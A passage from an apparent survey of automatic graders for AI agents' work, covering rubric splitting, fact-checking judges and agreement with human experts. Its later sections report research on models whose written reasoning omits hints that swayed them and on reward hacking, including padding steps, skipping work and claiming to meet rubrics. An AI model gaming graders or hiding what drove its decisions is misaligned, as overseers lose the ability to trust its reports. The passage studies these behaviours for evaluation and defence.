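Suppose the policy also lets the finance director authorise an urgent payment without the second approval. The coded rule must then accept either an earlier second approval or, for an urgent payment, an earlier authorisation by the director. A program can find the authorisation in the record but can't easily decide whether the payment was urgent. Im suggests turning each clause of a policy into its own check and keeping the parts that need interpretation separate. Here, the program could pass payments with a second approval, fail those with neither, and send those with only the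 director's authorisation to a person.

Rules can also contradict each other, so a grader needs an order of priority. Levy and colleagues rank the organisation's rules first, then the user's preferences, then the instructions for the task. If a user asks for a public software project but the organisation requires new projects to be private, the agent should make the project private. A grader without this ranking might fail the agent for disobeying the user.

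LEANGUARD ranks rules by type instead. It allows an action only if at least one rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds and no rule forbids it. A general permission to pay suppliers therefore can't override the requirement for a second approval. The director's exception has to be part of that requirement, because if it were added as a separate permission, the unmet requirement would still block the payment.

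Neither ranking helps when two rules of equal standing conflict, such as one that requires payment within 30 days and another that forbids payment until an absent manager has approved it. The agent can't comply with both, so a grader that applies each rule separately will fail it whatever it does. Someone with authority over the policy has to decide which rule takes precedence, and until then it may be fairest to score the agent on whether it reported the conflict.

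## Does splitting a judgment into smaller checks make it more accurate?

Most of the graders described so far answer many small questions instead of one large one. An expert rubric lists separate criteria, citation recall and precision add up verdicts on single claims, and rubrics compiled to code have one function per criterion. Small questions seem easier to get right, and a reader can see which answer lowered the score. But separate answers can miss how the parts fit together, and two direct tests had opposite results. In *JADE*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a grader built from many small checks matched experts much better than a judge that gave one overall score. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found that putting the whole rubric in one prompt usually beat splitting it.

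### From expert skills to a checklist

JADE grades business reports that agents write. Its designers at Alibaba wanted to avoid writing a new rubric for every task, so experts write a set of "skills" once for the whole field. A skill is a short template of what professionals expect from one kind of work. Under the skill for finding suppliers, for example, a report should include working links, contact details, minimum order quantities and a warning about risks such as forged certificates.

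Lin and colleagues tested the method on BizBench, their collection of 150 real requests from businesses looking for products, suppliers or market research. The 17 skills took less than 15 person-days to write, or under an hour of expert time per request. JADE grades a report in six steps:

1. Labels on the request select the relevant skills, about five on average.
2. A language model turns these skills into a checklist of yes-or-no questions for the request, without seeing the report.
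3. The model reads the report and adds questions about its factual claims and its reasoning.
4. A search agent checks each factual claim on the web and gives it a score between 0 and 1.
5. A model judge answers the other questions with 0, 0.5 or 1.
6. Any conclusion that depends on a failed fact gets 0, whatever the judge thought of it.

The scores then combine as follows:

reasoning score = sum of (weight × score after step 6) / sum of positive weights

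evidence score = average score of the factual claims

total = reasoning score × evidence score

Serious flaws have negative weights, and a negative reasoning score counts as 0 in the total.

Suppose JADE grades the memo about the $56,000 invoice, and the judge is as trusting as the second grader in the first section:

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's score | After the fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
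| Decides correctly whether the payment needs a second approval | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Identifies the policy rule that applies | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Presents the decision clearly | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Reasoning score | | 25 / 25 = 1.00 | 15 / 25 = 0.60 |

The search agent confirms the invoice amount and the €50,000 threshold but rejects the figure of €48,696, so the evidence score is 2/3. The total is 0.60 × 2/3 = 0.40. If the model that wrote the checklist had not recorded that the decision depends on the conversion, the total would have been 0.67. The search agent would also need access to the company's files, since the company's policy and rate table aren't on the web.

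### When a false fact should cancel a conclusion

Step 6 works well when a conclusion has nothing else to support it. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, an agent advised a clothing business to launch a "Coral Pink" coat because Pantone had named it its 2026 colour of the year. Pantone had actually chosen a white called "Cloud Dancer", so the idea scored zero. A judge that didn't check the fact might have praised it.

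In another example, the same rule seems too harsh. An agent converted coat prices of 999 to 1,199 Canadian dollars into "approximately" 730 to 875 US dollars. The search agent found that the exchange rate was about 1.5% off and gave the claim a score of 0.015, so JADE cancelled the pricing argument that relied on it. That argument was that the coats would cost far more than the average wool coat, which costs $300 to $400. It still holds at the correct rate, which puts the coats at about $719 to $863. A better rule would cancel an argument only if correcting the fact changes the conclusion, or at least allow for rounding.

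Taken literally, the formula can also cancel a penalty. Suppose the invoice checklist assigns a weight of −15 to the flaw of clearing a payment that breaches the policy, and the judge spots this flaw. The reasoning score is then (15 − 15) / 25 = 0. If the checklist marks the flaw as dependent on the false conversion, step 6 sets the flaw's score to 0 as well, and the total rises back to 0.40. Exempting negative criteria from step 6 would prevent this.

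### Agreement with five experts

To test JADE, Lin and colleagues had five experts score 180 reports, which six AI systems had written in response to 30 requests. For each report, they dropped the highest and lowest scores and averaged the other three. They compared several graders' scores with these averages, using the usual correlation and a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the reports.

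| Grader | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score from a model judge | 0.667 | 0.736 |
| Checklist from a model, without expert skills | 0.769 | 0.758 |
| Checklist based on expert skills | 0.844 | 0.800 |
| Full JADE | 0.858 | 0.862 |

The experts' individual scores had an average correlation of 0.831 with one another. JADE's correlation of 0.858 is with the experts' average score, which is easier to match because averaging removes some of their individual errors. If the experts were equally reliable, a sixth expert's scores would probably have a correlation of 0.88 or 0.89 with that average. JADE therefore comes close to a single expert but probably doesn't surpass one.

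Grading a report with JADE takes about 20 model calls and costs about $0.126, while a single overall judgment costs at most $0.013. Fact-checking is the most expensive part. Without it, JADE costs $0.057 and its correlation falls from 0.858 to 0.844, a difference that could be due to chance on 180 reports. Fact-checking improved the rank correlation more, and a company might want it anyway to find out which claims are false.

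Lin and colleagues also used the separate scores to look for patterns in the agents' weaknesses. Across 18 agent configurations, the average evidence score was 84.0%, but the score for the credibility of sources was only 48.2%. They use the term "citation laundering" for agents' reliance on secondary websites instead of official filings, statistics or other original documents.

However, the credibility score is a rough measure. It sorts websites into four tiers, with google.com and tiktok.com in the top tier alongside government sites, and unrecognised websites in the bottom tier. A small factory's own website could end up in the bottom tier, although it may be the best source for the factory's prices. Lin and colleagues tested seven models both with and without web tools, and their average credibility score was 47% with the tools and 52% without. A lower score with web tools would be odd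 if the score measured the quality of research, but less so if it mostly rewards well-known websites.

JADE's results in other fields vary. On 214 research tasks from the DR.BENCH benchmark, its scores correlated at 0.736 with scores from the benchmark's own rubrics. The correlation was lowest in sports, at 0.478, where many criteria require particular names that no general skill could supply. GPT-5 had written the skills for this test by summarising the benchmark's rubrics, which may have raised the correlation.

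JADE did much worse on *HealthBench*, again with skills that GPT-5 had summarised from the experts' criteria. On 474 medical questions, its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.228 with scores from the physicians' criteria. Lin and colleagues also report 0.530, but only after removing the fifth of cases where the two scores differed most, which raises the correlation almost automatically. Many of the removed cases depended on exact doses or guideline codes, so they help show where JADE fails. Someone deciding whether to use JADE on new medical questions should expect a correlation closer to 0.228.

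### RAND's five methods

Dev and colleagues had five models from OpenAI and Anthropic score work that experts had already scored. In the simplest method, the model gets the complete rubric in one prompt and gives one score. Two other methods split the judgment. In one, a model turns the rubric into a tree of criteria and sub-criteria, and a program adjusts their weights to fit artificial examples. In the other, a model decides in a separate call whether each item on a list is met, and the score is the number of items met.

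The last two methods change the prompt without splitting the judgment. One has a model rewrite the rubric in more detail, and the other automatically tunes the prompt on artificial examples.

Dev and colleagues measured how far each model's scores were from the experts':

error = average of |model's score − experts' score| / length of the scale

They tried each splitting method on only two of the four datasets. Here are the errors averaged over the five models:

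| Work to grade | Splitting method | Whole rubric | Split rubric | Models that improved with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | Tree of criteria | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0 of 5 |
| Chatbots' replies to harmful requests | Tree of criteria | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0 of 5 |
| Answers to biology questions | One call per item | 0.17 | 0.15 | 3 of 5 |
| Transcripts of agents ordering DNA | One call per item | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0 of 5 |

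Splitting reduced accuracy most on the replies to harmful requests. The experts were judging how far each reply complied, which is close to a single question. Breaking it into nine smaller questions and combining the answers may have moved the scores for clear cases towards the middle of the scale.

The biology results are an exception to the study's general advice to use a single rubric. Splitting the judgment helped the three smaller models and hurt the two larger ones. Most of the average improvement came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error fell from 0.263 to 0.155. Without Haiku, both methods had an average error of about 0.14. Dev and colleagues suspect that small models struggle to apply many criteria at once.

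The more elaborate prompts did no better. Rewriting the rubric hardly changed the results on essays for most models, but it raised the error on harmful requests from 0.10–0.15 to at least 0.43 for every model. Automatic tuning raised the error on essays to 0.30 or more for three of the five models, perhaps because the artificial examples differed too much from real essays.

The simple method also compared well with people who weren't specialists. GPT-4.1 with the whole rubric came closer to the experts' essay scores than three administrative assistants did. Grading 47 essays cost about $0.19 with GPT-4.1, compared with $300 with the assistants. On biology, GPT-4.1's advantage over three research assistants was too small to be statistically clear after accounting for differences between graders.

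### All the questions at once or one at a time

Anyone who splits a rubric also has to decide whether to ask the questions together or separately. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested both options with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two graders put every pair of answers in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

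In one experiment, the models judged how well chatbots had followed instructions:

| Form of the judgment | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Separate criteria, one call each | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Separate criteria, all in one call | 0.167 | 0.166 |

When the models answered all the questions in one call, their answers leaned heavily towards "yes". Asking each question in a separate call worked far better. On student essays, separate calls also did better in 20 of 26 comparisons, though usually by less. Huynh and colleagues attribute the difference to first impressions, which can influence a grader's later answers, as they do with people.

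The overall score seems to match human marks slightly better than separate calls do, but the rows use different human standards. The first row compares a model's overall scores with people's overall scores, while the others compare answers to the detailed questions. The same experts provided both sets of human marks, yet the two sets had a tau of only about 0.54. Splitting therefore changes what the grader measures, even when people do the grading. One likely reason is that counting "yes" answers weights every requirement equally, while an expert giving an overall score may care about some much more than others.

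The essay results suggest that splitting is more useful when the overall rubric is complicated. On one assignment, whose overall rubric contained many interlocking requirements, GPT-4o's scores matched people's better on most of the separate criteria than on the overall score. On two assignments with simpler rubrics, its overall scores matched better.

Newer models may be better at answering many questions at once. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had three inexpensive models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, judge criteria both one at a time and with the whole rubric in view. The method changed individual figures but none of the paper's main conclusions. The models gave a verdict on every criterion either way, so the experiment doesn't test whether a single overall score would be better. *Autorubric* (2026) also found that no single grader set-up worked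 best across chemistry marking, research reports and chatbot replies.

Rao and Callison-Burch also tested a cheaper way to run many small checks, using "decision models" that return a probability for each permitted answer and no explanation. Ordinary model judges cost 16 to 357 times as much but were significantly more accurate in at most 6 of the 27 comparisons for each decision model.

Making the small questions clearer doesn't necessarily make the answers more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) gave rubrics to five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Listing a rubric as sub-criteria slightly lowered the judges' agreement with one another on two datasets. They then had a model rewrite the sub-criteria on which the judges disagreed most. On news summaries, this raised the judges' agreement with one another by 0.069 over the original rubric, on a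 measure similar to kappa, but brought them no closer to the human experts. The clearer wording apparently led the judges to share an interpretation that differed from the experts'.

### Repairing the grader's own reasoning

A judge that reads the whole rubric at once still reasons about it in steps, and one bad step can make the score wrong. *EDIT* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a way to find and repair such steps while training a grader. In the paper's example, a grader gives two marks to a student's answer that deserves all four. It accepts two points, then rejects two correct phrases because their wording differs from the mark scheme.

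To find the faulty step, Wu and colleagues measure how likely the grader considers each possible mark after every step of its reasoning:

expected mark = sum of (each possible mark × its probability)

harm from a step = |expected mark after it − true mark| − |expected mark before it − true mark|

If the true mark is 4 and a step lowers the expected mark from 3.6 to 2.2, the error grows from 0.4 to 1.8, so the step's harm is 1.4. The model rewrites the most harmful steps using a checklist drawn from the mark scheme. A rewritten step becomes a training example only if the grader can continue from it to the true mark. A second stage of training rewards the grader for accurate final marks and reduces the reward if its expected mark strays too far along the way.

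Wu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model this way on answers to school exams. They measured agreement using a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. On questions the grader hadn't seen in training, agreement rose from 0.727 to 0.794 for Chinese exams, from 0.524 to 0.575 for British biology exams, and from 0.456 to 0.487 for British physics exams.

The checklist seems to be important to the method. In a test on history questions, agreement after the first stage fell from 0.863 to 0.817 when the model had to repair its steps without a checklist. The finished grader doesn't need the checklist, so small checks can be useful in training even if the grader later gives a single mark.

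Wu and colleagues also tested whether graders follow the mark scheme. They changed the scheme so that the correct mark moved by a known amount, then divided the change in the grader's mark by the change it should have made. A perfect grader would have a ratio of 1. When they rescaled the total points, the untrained model's ratio differed from 1 by 0.73 on average, and the best trained version's by 0.50. Even the trained grader apparently marked answers partly by its own standard. All the tests used short exam answers, so it is unclear whether the training would help with grading a 20-page report.

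### Why do the results conflict?

Whether splitting helps may depend more on the number of requirements than on the length of the work. In RAND's biology test, asking about one item at a time caused less error when the list of items was longer, though few questions had very long lists. Length could explain JADE's success, since long work is hard to judge all at once and BizBench reports are longer than student essays. But RAND's DNA-ordering transcripts can be several times as long as those reports, and grading them against the whole rubric at once worked better with all five models.

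The choice of measure could also explain part of the conflict. Lin and colleagues report correlations with the experts' scores, while Dev and colleagues report distances from them. JADE multiplies two scores, so its totals can be low even for fairly good reports. With the average evidence score of 0.84, a report would need a reasoning score of 0.95 to reach the 80% total that Lin and colleagues expect from professional work. Lowering every score in a similar way would hardly affect a correlation, but it could greatly increase the distance from the experts' scores. But Lin and colleagues also found that the plain judge was too generous and JADE's stricter scores were more realistic, so JADE might have done well on the distance measure too.

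Differences between the judge models can't explain much of the conflict, because both studies used GPT-4.1. JADE still reached a correlation of 0.827 when GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-5 as the judge, but splitting the judgment increased GPT-4.1's error on all four of RAND's datasets, though only barely on essays.

The most convincing explanation is that JADE added expert knowledge and RAND's splitting didn't. RAND's models had the complete expert rubric in both versions, so splitting gave them no new information. JADE's plain judge had no checklist, while the full system added criteria, professional standards and facts from the web.

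Tests of JADE with some parts removed support this explanation but don't show how much splitting contributes by itself. The full system raised the correlation by 0.191, and the checklist without expert skills accounts for 0.102 of that, just over half. The rank correlation rose by 0.126, but the same checklist accounts for only 0.022 of that, about a sixth. The checklist also gave the judge criteria to apply, so it did more than split the judgment.

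The medical results suggest more clearly that the gain in accuracy comes from added knowledge rather than from structure. On a sample of 175 *HealthBench* questions, a grader without JADE's structure had a rank correlation of 0.075 with the scores from the physicians' criteria. Adding the structure without the medical skills gave 0.061, while the full system reached 0.270. Huynh and colleagues' essay results fit this pattern, since examples and extra context improved GPT-4o's agreement with people on every criterion, even when it already judged each one separately.

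A direct test would give the plain judge all of JADE's expert skills in one prompt and ask for an overall score. If the correlation between that score and the experts' scores also reached about 0.84, splitting would be unnecessary for ranking reports, though separate checks would still help people find mistakes. For the invoice memo, giving the judge the policy and the rate table should come before deciding how to divide the questions.

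## Can poor work earn good step scores?

Even a judge that has the policy and the rate table depends partly on what the agent writes about its own work. A step can read well and still leave out what decided the result. When developers train an agent to raise its scores, the scores can go up without the work improving.

### Reasoning that leaves out the reason

Suppose the supplier had written "already approved by your finance team" on the $56,000 invoice, and the agent paid because of that note. If the agent's written reasoning discussed only the policy and the exchange rate, a step grader would be scoring steps that hadn't affected its decision to pay.

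Anthropic tested models for this kind of omission in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer. They used six kinds of hint, such as an expert's opinion or an answer key in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, as Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026). Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

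Young ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights. On average, they acknowledged 69.7% of the hints that had changed their answers, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated the test on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, in *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on* (2026). ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning.) Redwood couldn't reproduce Anthropic's figure for DeepSeek-R1 with a recent judge, Claude Opus 4.8, but came close with the much older Claude 3 Opus. The percentages therefore depend heavily on which model judges the reasoning.

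All thirty models acknowledged a hint less often when it pointed to the right answer than when it pointed to a wrong one. Few questions had correct hints, but the gap remained after Redwood removed questions that a model could sometimes answer unaided. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) similarly reports that the individual steps that mattered could be identified from the text alone reasonably well in wrong answers, but hardly at all in right ones. This is a problem because process grading has the most to add in runs with right answers.

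Many graders don't see the full reasoning. The newer Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models in Redwood's test show only a summary of it. The GPT-5.6 models rarely acknowledged the hints they followed, but the summaries may have dropped some acknowledgements. Final answers contain even less of the reasoning. In a keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces and 28.6% of final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion paper, found that reasoning and answer diverged in 55.4% of 10,506 cases. A grader that reads only the final answer would miss many influences that the agent mentioned in its reasoning.

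### Removing a step to see whether it matters

Another way to test written reasoning is to change it and see whether the answer changes too. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. On primary-school word problems, the answer changed this often:

| Model | Removals that changed the answer |
|---|---|
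| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 92.5% |
| o4-mini | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.4% |

A low figure doesn't prove that the reasoning was just for show. Kimi K2.5 solved 96% of these problems with written reasoning and only 2% without it, so it clearly needed the reasoning as a whole, though apparently not any single sentence, perhaps because other sentences contained the same information. Strong models may also solve such easy problems without writing anything down.

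The steps seem to matter more when the task is hard. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted an error into one step of a correct solution and made the model continue from there. A small Gemma model then gave a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on the word problems, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on hard reasoning tasks. The type of error also differed between these tests, but when they controlled for this, difficulty still had by far the larger effect.

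Steps near the end may matter less than they appear to. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an immediate answer. On average, three models settled on their final answer around the middle of the reasoning, often after a single decisive sentence. The reasoning after that point frequently contained doubts and rechecks that had almost no effect on the answer. When the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers before the decisive point, one model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered numbers after it. A step grader might well reward an agent for writing that it had double-checked the exchange rate, even if the check could no longer change the answer.

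### Accounts and records

An agent's written reasoning is its own account of its work, while its tool calls, the tools' replies and the documents it opened are records of that work. In the invoice case, the records show that the agent received a rate of 1.10 and scheduled a payment without a second approval, regardless of what it wrote in its reasoning. But they don't show why it used 1.15 instead, or whether a document it opened influenced the decision. A grader should therefore check facts against the records and use the written reasoning mainly to decide where to look.

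A good reply to the pessimistic results is that if a task is too hard for a model to do without writing, the important steps have to appear somewhere. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested this with mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve and clues that gave away the answer. Some clues were puzzles that the models could solve only by reasoning in writing. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found three in which a model plausibly hid both the clue and the steps for working it out.

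METR counted reasoning as faithful if it showed those steps, even if the model never admitted to using a clue. Models did not reliably admit it, even when the clues were complex. A grader may only need the steps to be visible, though. A second model read the reasoning without seeing the clue and caught 99.3% of the runs that had used one. It also wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest runs, which would be a problem if cheating were rare. If 10 of 1,000 runs involved cheating, it would flag about 38 honest runs along with the 10 cheating ones.

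Dhoot, in *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), found the same general pattern in 11 mostly newer models. They often followed simple hints without mentioning them but rarely followed hints that required a calculation. This is weaker evidence than METR's, since a model may ignore a complicated hint because it can't work it out or isn't inclined to try.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2026) argues that the hint tests confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. For some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed a hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. Letting models reason for longer also made them mention hints much more often. An accountant's working papers also leave things out, which doesn't by itself make them false.

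In professional work, the reply seems strongest for long calculations and plans. It is weaker for simple influences, such as the supplier's note or a client's preferred valuation, because a model can act on them without writing out any steps.

### When the score becomes the target

So far, the agent has not been trained to raise the grader's scores. If developers use those scores in reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model then learns to do whatever raises the score, including things that don't improve the work. Researchers call this reward hacking.

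The effect of step scores depends heavily on how training combines them. The table compares the seven-step invoice run from the section on learned graders with a padded version and a sound run. The invoice run keeps its invented scores from that section, the padded version adds ten easy steps scoring 0.90 each, and the sound run has seven steps scoring 0.95 each.

| Run | Sum of step scores | Lowest step score |
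|---|---|---|
| Wrong exchange rate, 7 steps | 5.28 | 0.30 |
| Wrong exchange rate, padded to 17 steps | 14.28 | 0.30 |
| Sound, 7 steps | 6.65 | 0.95 |

If training adds up the step scores, the padded run scores much higher than the sound one. Using only the lowest step score removes the benefit of padding, and the sound run then scores higher.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) report a related problem. They trained a step grader on OpenAI's human labels and used it to train three mathematics models. In one nine-step attempt, the model discussed the problem for three steps and spent the other six trying to solve it, with mistakes. Adding up the step scores made the discussion more likely and the flawed solution steps less likely. The model therefore learned to discuss problems without solving them, and training collapsed almost at once.

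The researchers then gave the worst step's score to that step and every step before it, and gave later steps nothing. This made the model less likely to produce the flawed attempt, especially its first wrong step. Models trained this way did about as well as models trained on checked final answers, with about 30% as many training steps. Adding a 10% share of rewards for checked answers produced the best model.

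Scoring a run by its worst step doesn't remove every shortcut. Cheng and colleagues also saw models compress their work into a single step or skip it, and a run with fewer steps has fewer chances to get a low score. Agents that give up early can get inflated scores for the same reason.

### Models trained against rubrics

Rubric scores can become less reliable during training in a similar way. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, using a model judge to apply the rubrics. Every 25 training steps, three stronger judges checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of these medical criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a better training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15%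 and 21%.

The judges' most common mistake was to mark a criterion with several parts as met when the answer met only some of them. Another was to give credit for something the answer only implied. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but both made the same kinds in similar proportions.

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can favour worse work if the rubric is incomplete. After a model was trained with the better judge, the three strong judges preferred its medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. No human graders confirmed these overall preferences, though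 the strong judges had agreed fairly well with human graders on single criteria.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics focused too much on what an answer should contain, which accounted for about 90% of the weight, and too little on what it should avoid. Their experiments and the dropout experiments described below both used rubrics from *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 110,000 rubrics written by language models. Li and colleagues found that adding penalties made their results worse. A model trained only on positive criteria scored 66.2 on *HealthBench*, compared with 63.2 when the rubrics also included penalties. They attribute this to the judge, which was often wrong about whether an answer had a fault, so the penalties added considerable noise.

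The two results are compatible, because the rubrics may need penalties that current judges may apply too poorly for training. The *HealthBench* comparison may also understate the value of penalties, since about three quarters of that test's weight rewards including content. A company could start with penalties that a program can check, such as one for making an unapproved payment.

Training can also lead a model to exploit the weakness of weighted sums that memo A illustrated in the section on expert rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that training tends to push a model towards the easier criteria, whose points make up for missing a critical one.

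### How each kind of grader is exposed

A rule-based grader passes anything that satisfies the rule. Cheng and colleagues found that their answer-checking program had accepted some long, highly repetitive solutions as correct, and training on these made the model collapse within five updates. Once someone notices a flaw like this, they can read the rule and fix it.

The weaknesses of a learned step grader aren't written down. Cheng and colleagues' grader scored discussion higher than solutions, though nobody had instructed it to, and this became obvious only when a model learned to exploit it. Fixing such a weakness may require new labels or, as in that case, a different way of using the scores.

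Model judges can be exploited because they have preferences and tend to accept what an answer claims about itself. Mahmoud and colleagues mention a 2025 study in which models added long evaluations of their own answers to persuade the judge. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly stated that its answers met the rubric even when the requested derivation was missing. Late in training, all eight of its answers got full marks on 41.2% of the questions, so their scores no longer distinguished them.

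A company that only grades finished work doesn't train its agent this way. But if it runs the agent many times and keeps the highest-scoring attempt, it will also tend to pick attempts the grader overrates.

### Defences and their limits

One defence is to withhold some of the criteria during training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, removed a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no single criterion always earned a reward. They scored the models on separate questions, using both the training judge and a stronger one. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%.

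Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On research questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, and by 16.4 points when half of the criteria were missing. The peaks were similar, so stopping training at the peak would have helped more than dropout did, but finding the peak took a judge that cost 20 times as much. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a cheaper signal, which compares the probability the model assigns to its rubric-guided answers with and without the rubric. In their experiments, this signal peaked within 100 training steps of the strong judges' score.

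Using several different graders makes it harder to exploit the quirks of any one, but it helps less if the graders share weaknesses, as Mahmoud and colleagues' two judges did. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists combinations of learned graders among the common defences, though its own method is to repair faulty rubrics before training starts. *OPD Before RL* instead has the judge quote the text that supports each content criterion, and checks the quotations. This should stop work from earning credit by merely claiming to meet a criterion, but a false statement that sounds relevant could still earn it.

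Human spot checks are another obvious defence, but no one seems to have directly tested how much they help during training. If 5% of the high-scoring runs are bad, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one bad run (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If 1% are bad, the same chance requires a sample of about 300. The reviewer also has to recognise the bad run, which takes more than reading the agent's explanation.

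## How closely do automatic graders match human review, and how is that tested?

Expert spot checks can show how often a grader is wrong if a company plans them as a test. Researchers have compared many graders with human reviewers, but a test's design can affect the result as much as the grader's quality does.

### A sound test

A company that wants to know whether a model judge can grade its invoice memos should test the judge on a random sample of memos from the agent it uses now, excluding any that were used to write or adjust the judge's prompt. Memos from last year's agent would be a poor substitute because that agent's mistakes were probably easier to spot.

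The experts should mark the memos without seeing the judge's scores, because people tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see (anchoring). *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) warns that reviewers may therefore confirm automatic labels that merely look plausible.

Hiding which system produced the work also helps. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people worked with a language model after reading a description that matched, overstated or understated its ability. Those who read an overstated description began with a better opinion of their model, and after three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed. The quality of their work depended on the actual model, not the description. These people rated a model as a whole, so the effect on an expert marking a single memo may be smaller, but removing the name takes very little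 effort.

Several experts should mark each memo, and the company should save their marks before the experts discuss them. For *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), three people labelled 299 items according to whether a model had agreed with a user inappropriately. They didn't see the automatic grader's labels, but they discussed conflicting cases before the researchers calculated agreement, so the figures don't measure how often people agree when they work independently.

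That study does separate missed cases from false alarms. The majority of annotators found inappropriate agreement in 131 items, and the grader flagged all of them, so all of its mistakes were false alarms among the other 168. But a grader that misses about 2% of such cases could still miss none in a sample of 131.

Results should also be reported separately for each criterion. In this invented example, experts and a judge marked 100 memos on two criteria from the invoice rubric. A false pass is a memo that the judge passed but the experts failed, and a false failure is the reverse.

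| Criterion | False passes | False failures | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the policy, the invoice and the rate | 1 of 5 | 1 of 95 | 98% |
| Gives the value in euros at the documented rate | 12 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 86% |
| Both together | 13 of 25 | 3 of 175 | 92% |

The judge missed 12 of the 20 wrong euro figures, despite an overall agreement of 92%. With only 20 memos containing this error, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%, so the company would need more faulty memos to measure it well.

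A test of how closely a grader matches human review should use labels made by people. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports agreement on 54 items of code, but experts scored only 15 of them. A model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39, so, as the paper acknowledges, its agreement figures mostly compare one model with another.

### The human agreement level as a yardstick

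As the *HealthBench* verdicts showed, even a perfect grader can't always agree with experts who disagree with one another. Suppose two experts each give the right pass-or-fail verdict on 80% of memos, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would agree with each other on 68% of memos (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and a perfect grader would agree with either of them on only 80%. A grader that agreed with one expert on 68% of memos would therefore do as well as the second expert, although 68% looks low without the human figure for comparison.

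As with JADE, a judge will usually match the average of several people's scores more closely than one person's, so it isn't fair to compare its agreement with that average to the agreement between individuals. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a judge's scores for 198 answers agreed better with people's average scores than the people agreed with one another. The paper suggests averaging as the likely reason.

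In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) measured how much the result changes when judges are compared with the average of several people instead of with individuals. On one criterion, the judges' average correlation with individual people was 0.418, lower than the 0.474 between people. The judges' correlation with the average of three people was 0.519, which made them look better than a human rater. The fair method is to leave one person out, then compare both that person and the judge with the remaining people.

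More basically, a grader can match an expert and still be wrong, since experts disagree with one another. In the example above, a grader with 68% agreement would also be right 80% of the time, but only if its mistakes were independent of the experts' mistakes. Two accountants who read only the tidy invoice memo would wrongly pass it, and a grader that accepted the memo without checking it would agree with them.

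The human agreement level is only as useful as the human review behind it. The experts need the policy, the rate table and enough time to redo the conversion. It also helps to include some memos whose correct verdict is certain, for example because someone planted a wrong exchange rate. These can reveal mistakes that the experts and the automatic judge share.

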